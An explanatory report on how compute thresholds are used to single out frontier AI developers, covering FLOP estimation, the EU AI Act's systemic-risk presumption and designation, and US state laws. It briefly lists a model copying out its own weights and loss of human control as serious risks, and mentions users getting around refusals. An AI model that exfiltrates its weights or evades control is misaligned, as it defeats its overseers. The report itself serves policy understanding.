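# Compute thresholds and regulatory designation of frontier AI developers

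## Why rules single out a few AI developers

Several laws and voluntary agreements place extra duties on the few companies that build the most capable AI models. Most of the laws identify these companies by a compute threshold, an amount of computing power used in training above which the duties begin. Other industries have similar thresholds. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets get closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve, and online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union must assess the risks they create for society. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a measurable quantity with a set value and subjects whoever is above it to more scrutiny.

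These companies are usually called frontier developers, but there is no agreed definition of the frontier. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists definitions based on capability relative to other models, on a mix of capability and risk, and on training compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, requires a model to outperform every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Unlike a fixed number, relative definitions like these adjust as the technology advances. They are awkward in a statute, though, because a company planning a new model does not yet know how the model will score or what its rivals will have released by then.

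### Training and the FLOP

A large AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight, and training sets these weights. To train a language model, a computer has the network predict the next word in a stretch of text, compares the prediction with the real word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. This first stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts. In the next stage, post-training, developers fine-tune the model on smaller, chosen datasets and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, such as a correct answer in mathematics,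 and penalizes bad ones. Inference compute is the computing power used later, when people use the finished model.

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. FLOP/s is a chip's speed, the number of FLOP it performs each second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) shows how training compute and chip speed are related. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

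Legal compute thresholds are powers of ten. 10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10²⁶ is ten times as much. About 53,000 A100 chips running at top speed would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in a week and 10²⁶ in ten weeks. Real runs take a few times longer because chips never sustain their top speed. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP for Meta's Llama 2-70B and 2 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-4, both from 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first known model above 10²⁶. Its successor, Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶, the largest run among Epoch AI's published key findings. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). At that pace, the largest runs grow tenfold about every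 17 months.

### Why more compute has meant more capability

Developers pay for runs of this size because larger runs have, so far, produced better models. Researchers call the regularity a scaling law. It relates compute to loss, a score for how far a model's predictions fall from the real data, where lower is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

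Here C is compute, L∞ is the floor below which more compute cannot reduce the loss, and A and α are positive numbers that researchers fit to the results of training runs. Loss falls steadily as compute grows, but α is often small in language models, so large reductions are very expensive. If α were 0.05, for example, ten times the compute would remove about 11 percent of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss would take about a million times the compute.

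Kaplan and colleagues observed the pattern in language models in 2020, across several orders of magnitude. They advised putting most of any extra compute into a bigger model, but Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the model and its dataset should grow in proportion. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which recounts this history, finds similar regularities in reinforcement learning, where the best model size and training settings change predictably with compute. These laws are empirical fits to past runs, and the slope differs between experimental settings.

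Lower loss matters to a regulator only if it makes a model more capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, Epoch AI found that most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP did hardly better than guessing, and that above that level scores rose by around 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. The models date mostly from 2023 and 2024, and even among them compute predicted scores only loosely. Google's Gemma 2 27B used a tenth of GPT-4's compute and scored 35 percent to GPT-4's 33, a gap within the margin of error. Gemma came out a year later, after training methods had improved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that efficiency improves by a factor of two to six each year.

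Compute has since become a weaker guide. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning and inference compute. The same report notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, yet does better on a range of tests. Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, passes on abilities with little compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives pre-training compute as a good example of how a proxy can go wrong. Yet *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing regimes and found that every one attaches duties to training compute and none to inference compute. Although compute is a poor way to rank one model against another, Epoch AI concludes from the whole record that more compute, power and data have consistently led to better performance.

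### Why lawmakers chose compute

A legislator worried about dangerous models would rather measure danger directly, but training compute is known sooner. Companies budget for a large run in advance and can estimate its compute before it starts, so a rule based on compute can require, for instance, strong protection against theft of the model during training. A threshold on test scores could not do that. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained or even released it. Figures on users arrive even later. Bommasani and colleagues make the general point that it is hard to expect a developer to follow rules for training if it finds out only after deployment that they applied.

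The cost of compute also keeps universities and small companies below the threshold. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that the chips for a 10²⁵ run would cost about $7 million and those for a 10²⁶ run about $70 million, at a rental rate they called rather optimistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of a current frontier run at approximately $500 million and projects $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs for released models took about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, and 12 and 23 percent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure of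 all kinds in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Few companies can afford such sums, so a high enough threshold covers only a few developers.

Training compute is also hard to game. A developer might be able to lower a model's score on one test without losing much else, but using less training compute with the same methods makes the whole model worse. Outsiders can in principle check the figure, because the companies that rent out chips can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model or its data. In practice, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the United States and the UK all relied on figures from the developers themselves, with no independent technical means of confirming them.

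Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve as an initial filter. Compute tracks loss, loss tracks capability, and capability tracks risk, but each link is loose, so compute is only a crude proxy for risk. They therefore pair crude measures with light, reversible duties and reserve burdensome ones for models that closer testing has shown to be risky. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute. Bommasani and colleagues are more skeptical, arguing that if governments use compute thresholds at all, they should use them only as an easy first screen and never alone. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds a clear lack of consensus in the literature and cites Hooker's 2024 argument that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that governments should avoid such thresholds.

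### Four ways of picking out a developer

Choosing a quantity to measure leaves open who decides that the rules apply to a given company. Existing rules handle this in four ways.

An automatic threshold covers every developer above it without an official decision. Under US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since rescinded, a company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to report to the government. A rebuttable presumption also uses a threshold, but the developer can contest the result. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, its term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Designation is an official decision that names a particular model or company. For example, the EU's AI Office can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts it under the same duties as those above. In self-identification,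 companies accept commitments without an authority naming them, as 20 did by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit.

Each of these methods has a different weakness. Automatic thresholds are predictable, but they depend on companies to count their own FLOP and report themselves. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI law in New York that let firms judge whether it covered them, which led to widespread "null compliance". A presumption reduces the errors of a fixed threshold but invites disputes over individual models. Self-identification covers only the companies that volunteer. Designation can cover a small but dangerous model that falls below a threshold, but only if an official notices the model and can defend the choice.

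### What the rules require, and the problem of racing

The duties fall into three kinds. Disclosure means telling the government or the public about matters such as a planned large training run, the contents of the company's safety plan, or an accident. Precautions are steps a developer takes while its work continues, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or guarding its weights against theft. Slowing down means delaying or limiting the training, internal use or release of more capable models.

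Most rules in force require disclosure and precautions. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks, all of which call for a written safety framework, its publication, an assessment of risks and measures to reduce them. California's S.B. 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024, and newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York left the provision out. Outright limits on training appear mainly in proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines eight plans for international agreements, four of which would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute. These limits range from 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have ruled out GPT-4, to 10²⁷ FLOP, which would have allowed Grok 4.

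The selection's required accuracy depends on which of these duties it triggers. If a threshold catches a harmless model and the duty is disclosure, the developer writes an unnecessary report. The same error can waste hundreds of millions of dollars if the duty is to stop training, while training continues on a dangerous model just below the threshold.

Slowing down also differs in that how much it hurts one company depends on what the others do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed before risk management. Two developers with about equally strong models might both prefer a slower overall pace, so that safety research can catch up. But a company that slows alone risks losing customers, investors and staff to its rival, and the rival also benefits from any safety gained by the delay. Each would therefore prefer that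 the other slow down, and if both wait for that, neither does. A company in the lead has a further reason to hesitate. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works from the frontier could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost, although their figures cover only three companies and do not establish how much followers save in practice.

A compute threshold puts the same duties on every developer above it. A threshold is enough for a duty to publish a safety plan, since all of them can publish at once. They could also all slow development at once if a law required it and covered every serious rival. If the law covers only some rivals, or if the aim is for only some developers to slow down, someone has to decide which developers those are.

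## How training compute is counted

Training compute is always an estimate, which a developer can calculate from the size of the model and its training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Regulators and lawmakers must also decide which stages of a model's development count toward the total, and the European Union, California and New York have made different choices.

### Counting from the model and its data

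The first method needs two numbers. One is the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, nearly all of which are weights. The other is the number of tokens in the training data, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. For a language model, training compute C is approximately

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. To predict the next token, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about twice as much arithmetic, another 4 FLOP.

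Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This shortcut ignores the computation needed to relate each token to the others in a text, which grows with the text's length. In their advice to the European Commission on measuring compute, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*) compare the shortcut for Llama with a fuller calculation. The fuller calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a difference of about 6 percent. Meta trained Llama mostly on texts of around 8,000 tokens. A developer would need the fuller calculation for a model trained mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

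Many newer models have a design called mixture-of-experts, in which only some of the parameters work on any given token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released at the end of 2024, has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion at a time. Idle parameters perform no arithmetic, so only the active ones go into the formula. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the result is

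6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

a third of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Someone who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10²⁵ and place the model well above it.

Both models are now old. Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, took some 13 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B.

### Counting from the chips

The second method multiplies the number of chips (n) by the top speed of each (H), the share of that speed they achieve (U, for utilization) and the length of the run in seconds (t):

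$$C = n \times H \times U \times t$$

Chip utilization is usually between 20 and 60 percent when developers train language models, according to Erben and colleagues. Chips sit idle part of the time while data arrives from memory or an earlier calculation finishes.

Take a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the size that xAI's site in Memphis reached in July 2024. Each H100 has a top speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 40 percent utilization, the cluster performs

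100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

It would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days, 10²⁶ in about 29 days, and about 3 × 10²⁶ in 90 days.

A chip's top speed depends on how precisely it stores each number. An H100 reaches 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), every operation counts equally, whatever its precision. If the cluster above trained with 8-bit numbers at the same utilization, it would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. A developer that used the wrong speed from the data sheet would get a compute estimate that is off by a factor of two.

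Each method provides a check on the other. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B. At 40 percent utilization, those chips would need about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within the two to four months large runs usually take.

The two methods also have different weaknesses. The first formula assumes that the model learns from every token it processes. In reinforcement learning, a model may write many attempts at a problem and learn from only a few of them, so the formula misses much of the work unless the developer adds it separately. Counting from the chips includes all of it. But a chip-based count cannot separate two jobs that share a chip, and it leaves out computing on someone else's hardware, such as when a developer pays to use another company's model to write training data. Erben and colleagues prefer the chip method for regulation because it is simple and reveals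 less about a model's design, but they still advise requiring both, while the European Commission lets companies choose.

### What goes into the EU total

The EU AI Act applies its 10²⁵ threshold to the "cumulative" compute used in training. An explanatory passage in the Act mentions pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission set out its reading in July 2025. As a general rule, providers, the EU's term for companies that place a model on its market, should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines do not bind companies, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They include these examples:

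| Compute spent on | Counts toward 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and other post-training by the provider | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data the provider discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the provider builds into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Testing the model | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
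| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |

Post-training can push a model over the threshold. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 14 trillion tokens, which takes 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek spent about 20 percent of its compute budget for R1, a reasoning model, on post-training. If this company spent the same share, its total would be 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission also treats everything a provider later does to a model as part of the same model's life. A model released below the threshold can therefore cross it through updates, so the provider has to keep counting compute after release.

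Synthetic data is text or other material that an AI model produces for use in training. Generating it requires only the prediction step, so it takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. If a model with 405 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens and the developer keeps the best tenth, the total rises by 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because the European Commission also counts the rejected tokens. The developer could exclude all of this compute if the same data were publicly accessible, because the Commission reasons that such data may be impossible to distinguish from anything else on the internet.

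Erben and colleagues would have left synthetic data out of the count. They argue that a developer can store it and use it to train several models, and that an auditor would struggle to tell which model wrote a text or how many drafts the developer discarded. These difficulties are real, but the Commission could hardly have ignored synthetic data generation, since the Act names it explicitly.

Combined models raise a similar dispute. If a developer builds one large model out of ten existing ones, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the compute for all ten counts under the Commission's rule, for a total of 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, arguing that joining models adds few new abilities. They concede that a company could use this to hide compute by attaching many slightly smaller models to a big one.

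The treatment of distillation favors small models trained on the outputs of large ones. A company could spend 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP training a large model, use its outputs to train a small one with 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave the large model's training out of the small model's total. The compute used to generate any private training data with the large model would still seem to count as synthetic data generation, but the total could stay far below 10²⁵ FLOP.

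### When one company modifies another's model

Many companies modify a model that someone else has trained, especially when its weights are free to download. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the modification changes the original significantly. Its rule of thumb is that a modification is significant if it took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

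For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the training compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. For DeepSeek-V3, it is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The European Commission chose a relative test because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more compute. It acknowledges that few modifications now reach this level and describes the test as mainly forward-looking. When a company's modification reaches it, the company's documentation has to cover only the modification, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

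The test becomes stricter when the original developer keeps its figures secret. If the modifying company cannot know or estimate the original compute, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A company modifying a model of Llama's size whose original compute is unknown would thus reach the limit with about a quarter of the compute it could use on Llama itself.

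### California and New York

California's S.B. 53, signed in September 2025, has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the total includes the original training run and later modifications, such as fine-tuning. A model that takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations to pre-train would cross the threshold if its developer used another 1.5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The comparison lists no counterpart to the EU's detailed rules on synthetic data or its one-third test.

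The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before later amendments, covers a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost is more than $5 million, regardless of the smaller model's own FLOP count. In the EU, by contrast, little of the compute used to train the larger model counts toward the smaller model's total.

A fixed dollar limit allows more compute as computing gets cheaper. At 2024 prices, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million, so $5 million bought about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much compute each year. At that rate, $5 million would buy about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP two years later, so a developer could distill a considerably larger model before the clause applied.

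### How accurate the figures are

Companies have to make their first estimate before a large run begins, when they can only predict utilization and the length of the run. The European Commission therefore accepts any method that the provider judges accurate to within 30 percent. A provider could estimate 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and still meet this rule if the true total were 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. A company that crosses the threshold reports its total to two significant figures and describes how it reached it.

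Outsiders have less information, because few developers publish their training compute or explain how they calculated it. The two methods give similar results when all the inputs are available. When researchers have to guess some inputs, the results can differ by up to a factor of two, according to a 2022 comparison that Erben and colleagues cite. Even when the methods agree, both estimates may be off by more than that, because they may rely on the same incorrect report.

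OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips. Someone who knew only that, and assumed a utilization of 20 to 60 percent and a run of two to four months, would estimate its training compute at anywhere from 8 × 10²⁴ to 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That range includes both the EU's threshold and Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Such errors matter less for a model far above the threshold. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 would have to be 50 times too high for the model to fall below 10²⁵, but only five times too high for it to fall below California's threshold of 10²⁶.

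### Checking what developers report

Regulators still depend on developers' own compute figures, though the EU has the strongest powers to question them. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff the week before (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

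The easiest check is to ask a company for both calculations and compare them. Erben and colleagues suggest that a gap of more than tenfold would be evidence of a false report. Smaller gaps are weak evidence, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A company that made up a consistent set of figures would pass this check. The regulator could add a third estimate based on the electricity used in training, which providers already have to document, but the electricity figure also comes from the company.

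Cloud companies, which rent out chips, can supply independent evidence. Their billing records show how many chips a customer used, of what type and for how long. These records cover every quantity in the chip formula except utilization, which the cloud company can measure or the regulator can assume. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this method as ready for use today.

An estimate based on a customer's bill is only an upper limit, because the bill covers everything the customer did with the chips. Experiments do not count toward the EU total, yet they take up much of a developer's research compute. By Denain and Wu's estimates, research compute alone could be four to ten times the figure a company has to report. For a closer estimate, a regulator would need to know which jobs trained the model.

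Researchers have trained classifiers to recognize AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an accuracy of 95 percent across ten types of model, in tests that assumed a cooperative customer. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on training that a developer has disguised as other work, and they are less accurate when a developer spreads a run across several cloud companies. Recognizing AI training also doesn't show which model the work was for.

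Some developers own their data centers or belong to the same company as their cloud supplier, so there is no independent party to ask for records. About 75 percent of data centers are also outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues conclude that to get records from them, the EU would need cooperation from other governments or a way to enforce its law abroad. They suggest a voluntary version in which developers ask their cloud supplier for records to support their own reports.

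If a developer never reports a run, the regulator has no figure to check and must first find out who has enough chips. Cloud companies could verify the identity of large customers, as banks do, though a customer might split its work among several providers. Governments could also keep a register of large clusters. The 2023 US executive order required companies to report clusters with a top speed above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is about what 100,000 H100 chips can reach. Power meters and infrared images can reveal a large undeclared site, but regulators cannot tell from power use alone whether it is training AI or running, say, climate simulations. Employees may know more than these methods would show, and the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to those who report violations.

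The most direct solution would be a tamper-resistant meter on the chip itself. H100 chips already count their operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and anyone who controls the chip's built-in software can access them. One proposal would add 10,000 small security circuits to each chip, using less than 1 percent of its area. Each circuit would allow a set amount of computation and then require a new authorization. No working prototype exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and that it would take another four years to become common enough to be useful. If work had started when the study appeared in April 2026, the meters would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034.

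## How the EU AI Act presumes and designates systemic risk

The EU AI Act sorts general-purpose AI models into two tiers. All providers must document their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission can also designate a model as having it.

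Tamarack is an imaginary Canadian company that owns 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips and wants to sell its models in the EU.

### Crossing the two thresholds

Tamarack's first model is a chatbot with 8 billion parameters. Training it on 5 trillion tokens took about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, but it includes no test for this. The European Commission therefore expects a model to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or generate images or video from a text prompt. The threshold is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset, about 17 trillion tokens by the usual formula.

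The chatbot meets both conditions, but the indicator can be wrong in either direction. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech. It generates text and is well above the 10²³ FLOP threshold, but it isn't general-purpose because it has a single use. A model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. As a foreign company, Tamarack must also appoint a representative in the EU before it releases the chatbot there.

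Tamarack's second model is far larger, with 200 billion active parameters to be trained on 20 trillion tokens. Training will take about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts the model in the upper tier unless Tamarack can show otherwise. The legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and compute is only evidence of them. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission can add benchmarks and other indicators, but it had added none when it published its guidelines in July 2025. Compute was then the only trigger, apart from a rule for large modifications of models already in the tier.

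Under the Act, a risk counts as systemic only if it comes specifically from a model's high-impact capabilities and significantly affects the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on the model.

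### Notifying the Commission

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The second condition can make the notice due much earlier. At 40 percent utilization, Tamarack's chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP around day 29 of training and finish around day 69. If the two weeks started only when the model reached the threshold, the notice would be due around day 43, when the run was more than half over.

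Under the European Commission's guidelines, the two-week notification period starts when Tamarack estimates its training compute before the run. Because that estimate is above the threshold, the notice may be due before training begins. If the estimate had been 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Tamarack would not yet have had to notify the Commission, but it would have had to keep tracking its compute and give notice as soon as it became reasonably likely to exceed the threshold.

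Tamarack does not need the Commission's permission to train the model. Article 52 contains no waiting period, so Tamarack can start training the day after it sends the notice, or before. If Tamarack does not send the notice and the Commission finds out about the model, the Commission can designate the model as having systemic risk and fine the company. Tamarack's duties would then date back to when the model met the condition.

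### Arguing against the presumption

When it submits its notice, Tamarack may also argue that the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risk. The company bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must manifestly call the presumption into question.

One approach is to argue that the model is not among the most advanced. Tamarack has a reasonable case, since Grok 4 took about 20 times as much compute as Tamarack plans to use. Tamarack would submit benchmark scores or, before training, forecasts based on scaling laws. The Commission strongly advises providers to add details such as the model's design, training data and expected use of tools. It considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold and anything else that affects capability, so using less compute would not help Tamarack much if better training methods had made its model as capable as the most advanced ones.

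The European Commission's standard for "most advanced" rises as models improve, so two identical models could be judged differently if their providers notified the Commission two years apart. The 10²⁵ figure stays fixed unless the Commission changes it, although the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page describes it as under review.

The other approach is to concede that the model is highly capable but argue that it still poses no systemic risk. This is harder because the Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for that argument. If Tamarack trained its model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, the Commission would count that toward Tamarack's duty to reduce risk but still place the model in the upper tier. This makes sense, since users can sometimes get around refusals and a company can weaken its safeguards later. But it leaves providers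 little to argue, and the guidelines include no example of an argument that would work.

If the Commission intends to reject Tamarack's arguments, it must send the company a draft of its decision and let it respond. Tamarack can also see the file, except for confidential material, and the final decision must give reasons. Article 52 sets no deadline for this decision, but the duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case, so a company cannot delay them by submitting a weak argument.

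If the Commission accepts Tamarack's arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the company. Tamarack must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for example, if further post-training makes the model much more capable than forecast. The Commission can reverse its decision after such a change, or if Tamarack's information was seriously incomplete or misleading.

### Designation below the threshold

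Tamarack trained its third model with only 10²⁴ FLOP, partly on outputs of its larger model. The model works as an agent, a program that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, and thousands of European businesses use it. The presumption of systemic risk does not apply, but the Commission can designate the model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

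The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent AI experts that had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began in August 2026. In either case, it has to consider seven criteria from Annex XIII of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the dataset, for example in tokens
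- the training compute, which the Commission can also judge from the cost, length or energy use of training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other tests, including how well the model learns new tasks, how autonomously it works and which tools it can access
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model
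- the number of registered end users

The annex does not rank or weight these criteria. If 10,000 European businesses have registered to use Tamarack's agent, that establishes the model's reach, but the Commission must still judge whether its capabilities or impact as a whole are equivalent to those of the leading models. The user test also works poorly for models with freely downloadable weights, because a company can run one itself without registering.

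Autonomy may matter more for Tamarack. The European Commission says in its FAQ that a model's level of autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive. It could therefore designate a small, cheap model that is unusually good at acting on its own.

Designation brings the same duties as the presumption, starting when the Commission informs the provider. Tamarack can request a reassessment after six months, but it needs objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision, such as the release of newer models far more capable than its own. If the Commission keeps the designation, Tamarack has to wait another six months before it can ask again. Article 52 gives no similar right to providers whose models entered the tier through the presumption. They present their arguments when they notify the Commission.

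### No public list of models

The European Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Its *Article 52* page sets out this duty but linked to no list in late October 2026. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), also from the Commission, does not mention a list or name any designated model. The Commission has not publicly confirmed designating any model.

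Any model above 10²⁵ FLOP on the EU market belongs to the upper tier automatically, unless the Commission has accepted a rebuttal. But outsiders have to work out which models those are from estimates of training compute, and they cannot tell whether any provider has received an exemption. Businesses that build on a model have the same difficulty finding out whether its provider has the extra duties.

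### What providers in the upper tier must do

Article 55 contains the main duties. As the European Commission summarizes them, Tamarack must test its model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. It must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

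Systemic risks include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over a model. The European Commission counts the theft of a model's weights, or the model copying them out by itself, as a serious incident. The duties for models with systemic risk last for the model's whole life, which the Commission considers to start with the large pre-training run. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply.

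The Act normally exempts a model that a provider builds into its own system for purely internal work, if the work is not essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

A provider that releases an open-weight model under a free and open license, without charging for it, is exempt from some documentation requirements and need not appoint an EU representative. These exemptions end once the model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, which places it in the upper tier. That is reasonable given the purpose of the tier, since people can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. But open release also makes the tier's duties harder to carry out, because the provider cannot watch how people use their copies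 or correct those copies after an incident.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is short and general. A voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts, explains in detail how a provider can comply. One of its three chapters, on safety and security, is for models with systemic risk.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed. Companies that refuse to sign must still comply with Article 55. Meta therefore has to show its compliance another way, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the Code, and it can expect more requests for information. The AI Office focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, and the Commission may count their commitments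 in their favor when it sets a fine.

The Code's safety chapter leaves important judgments to providers, who set and justify their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that this hides value judgments behind technical language. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for dangerous abilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks. OpenAI disclosed this cautious choice, but nothing in the Code required it, and another company could make its model look safer by counting refusals as failures. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where companies make such choices, so that it can compare them. That would make the choices easier to challenge, though it would not set a common limit on risk.

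### Fines

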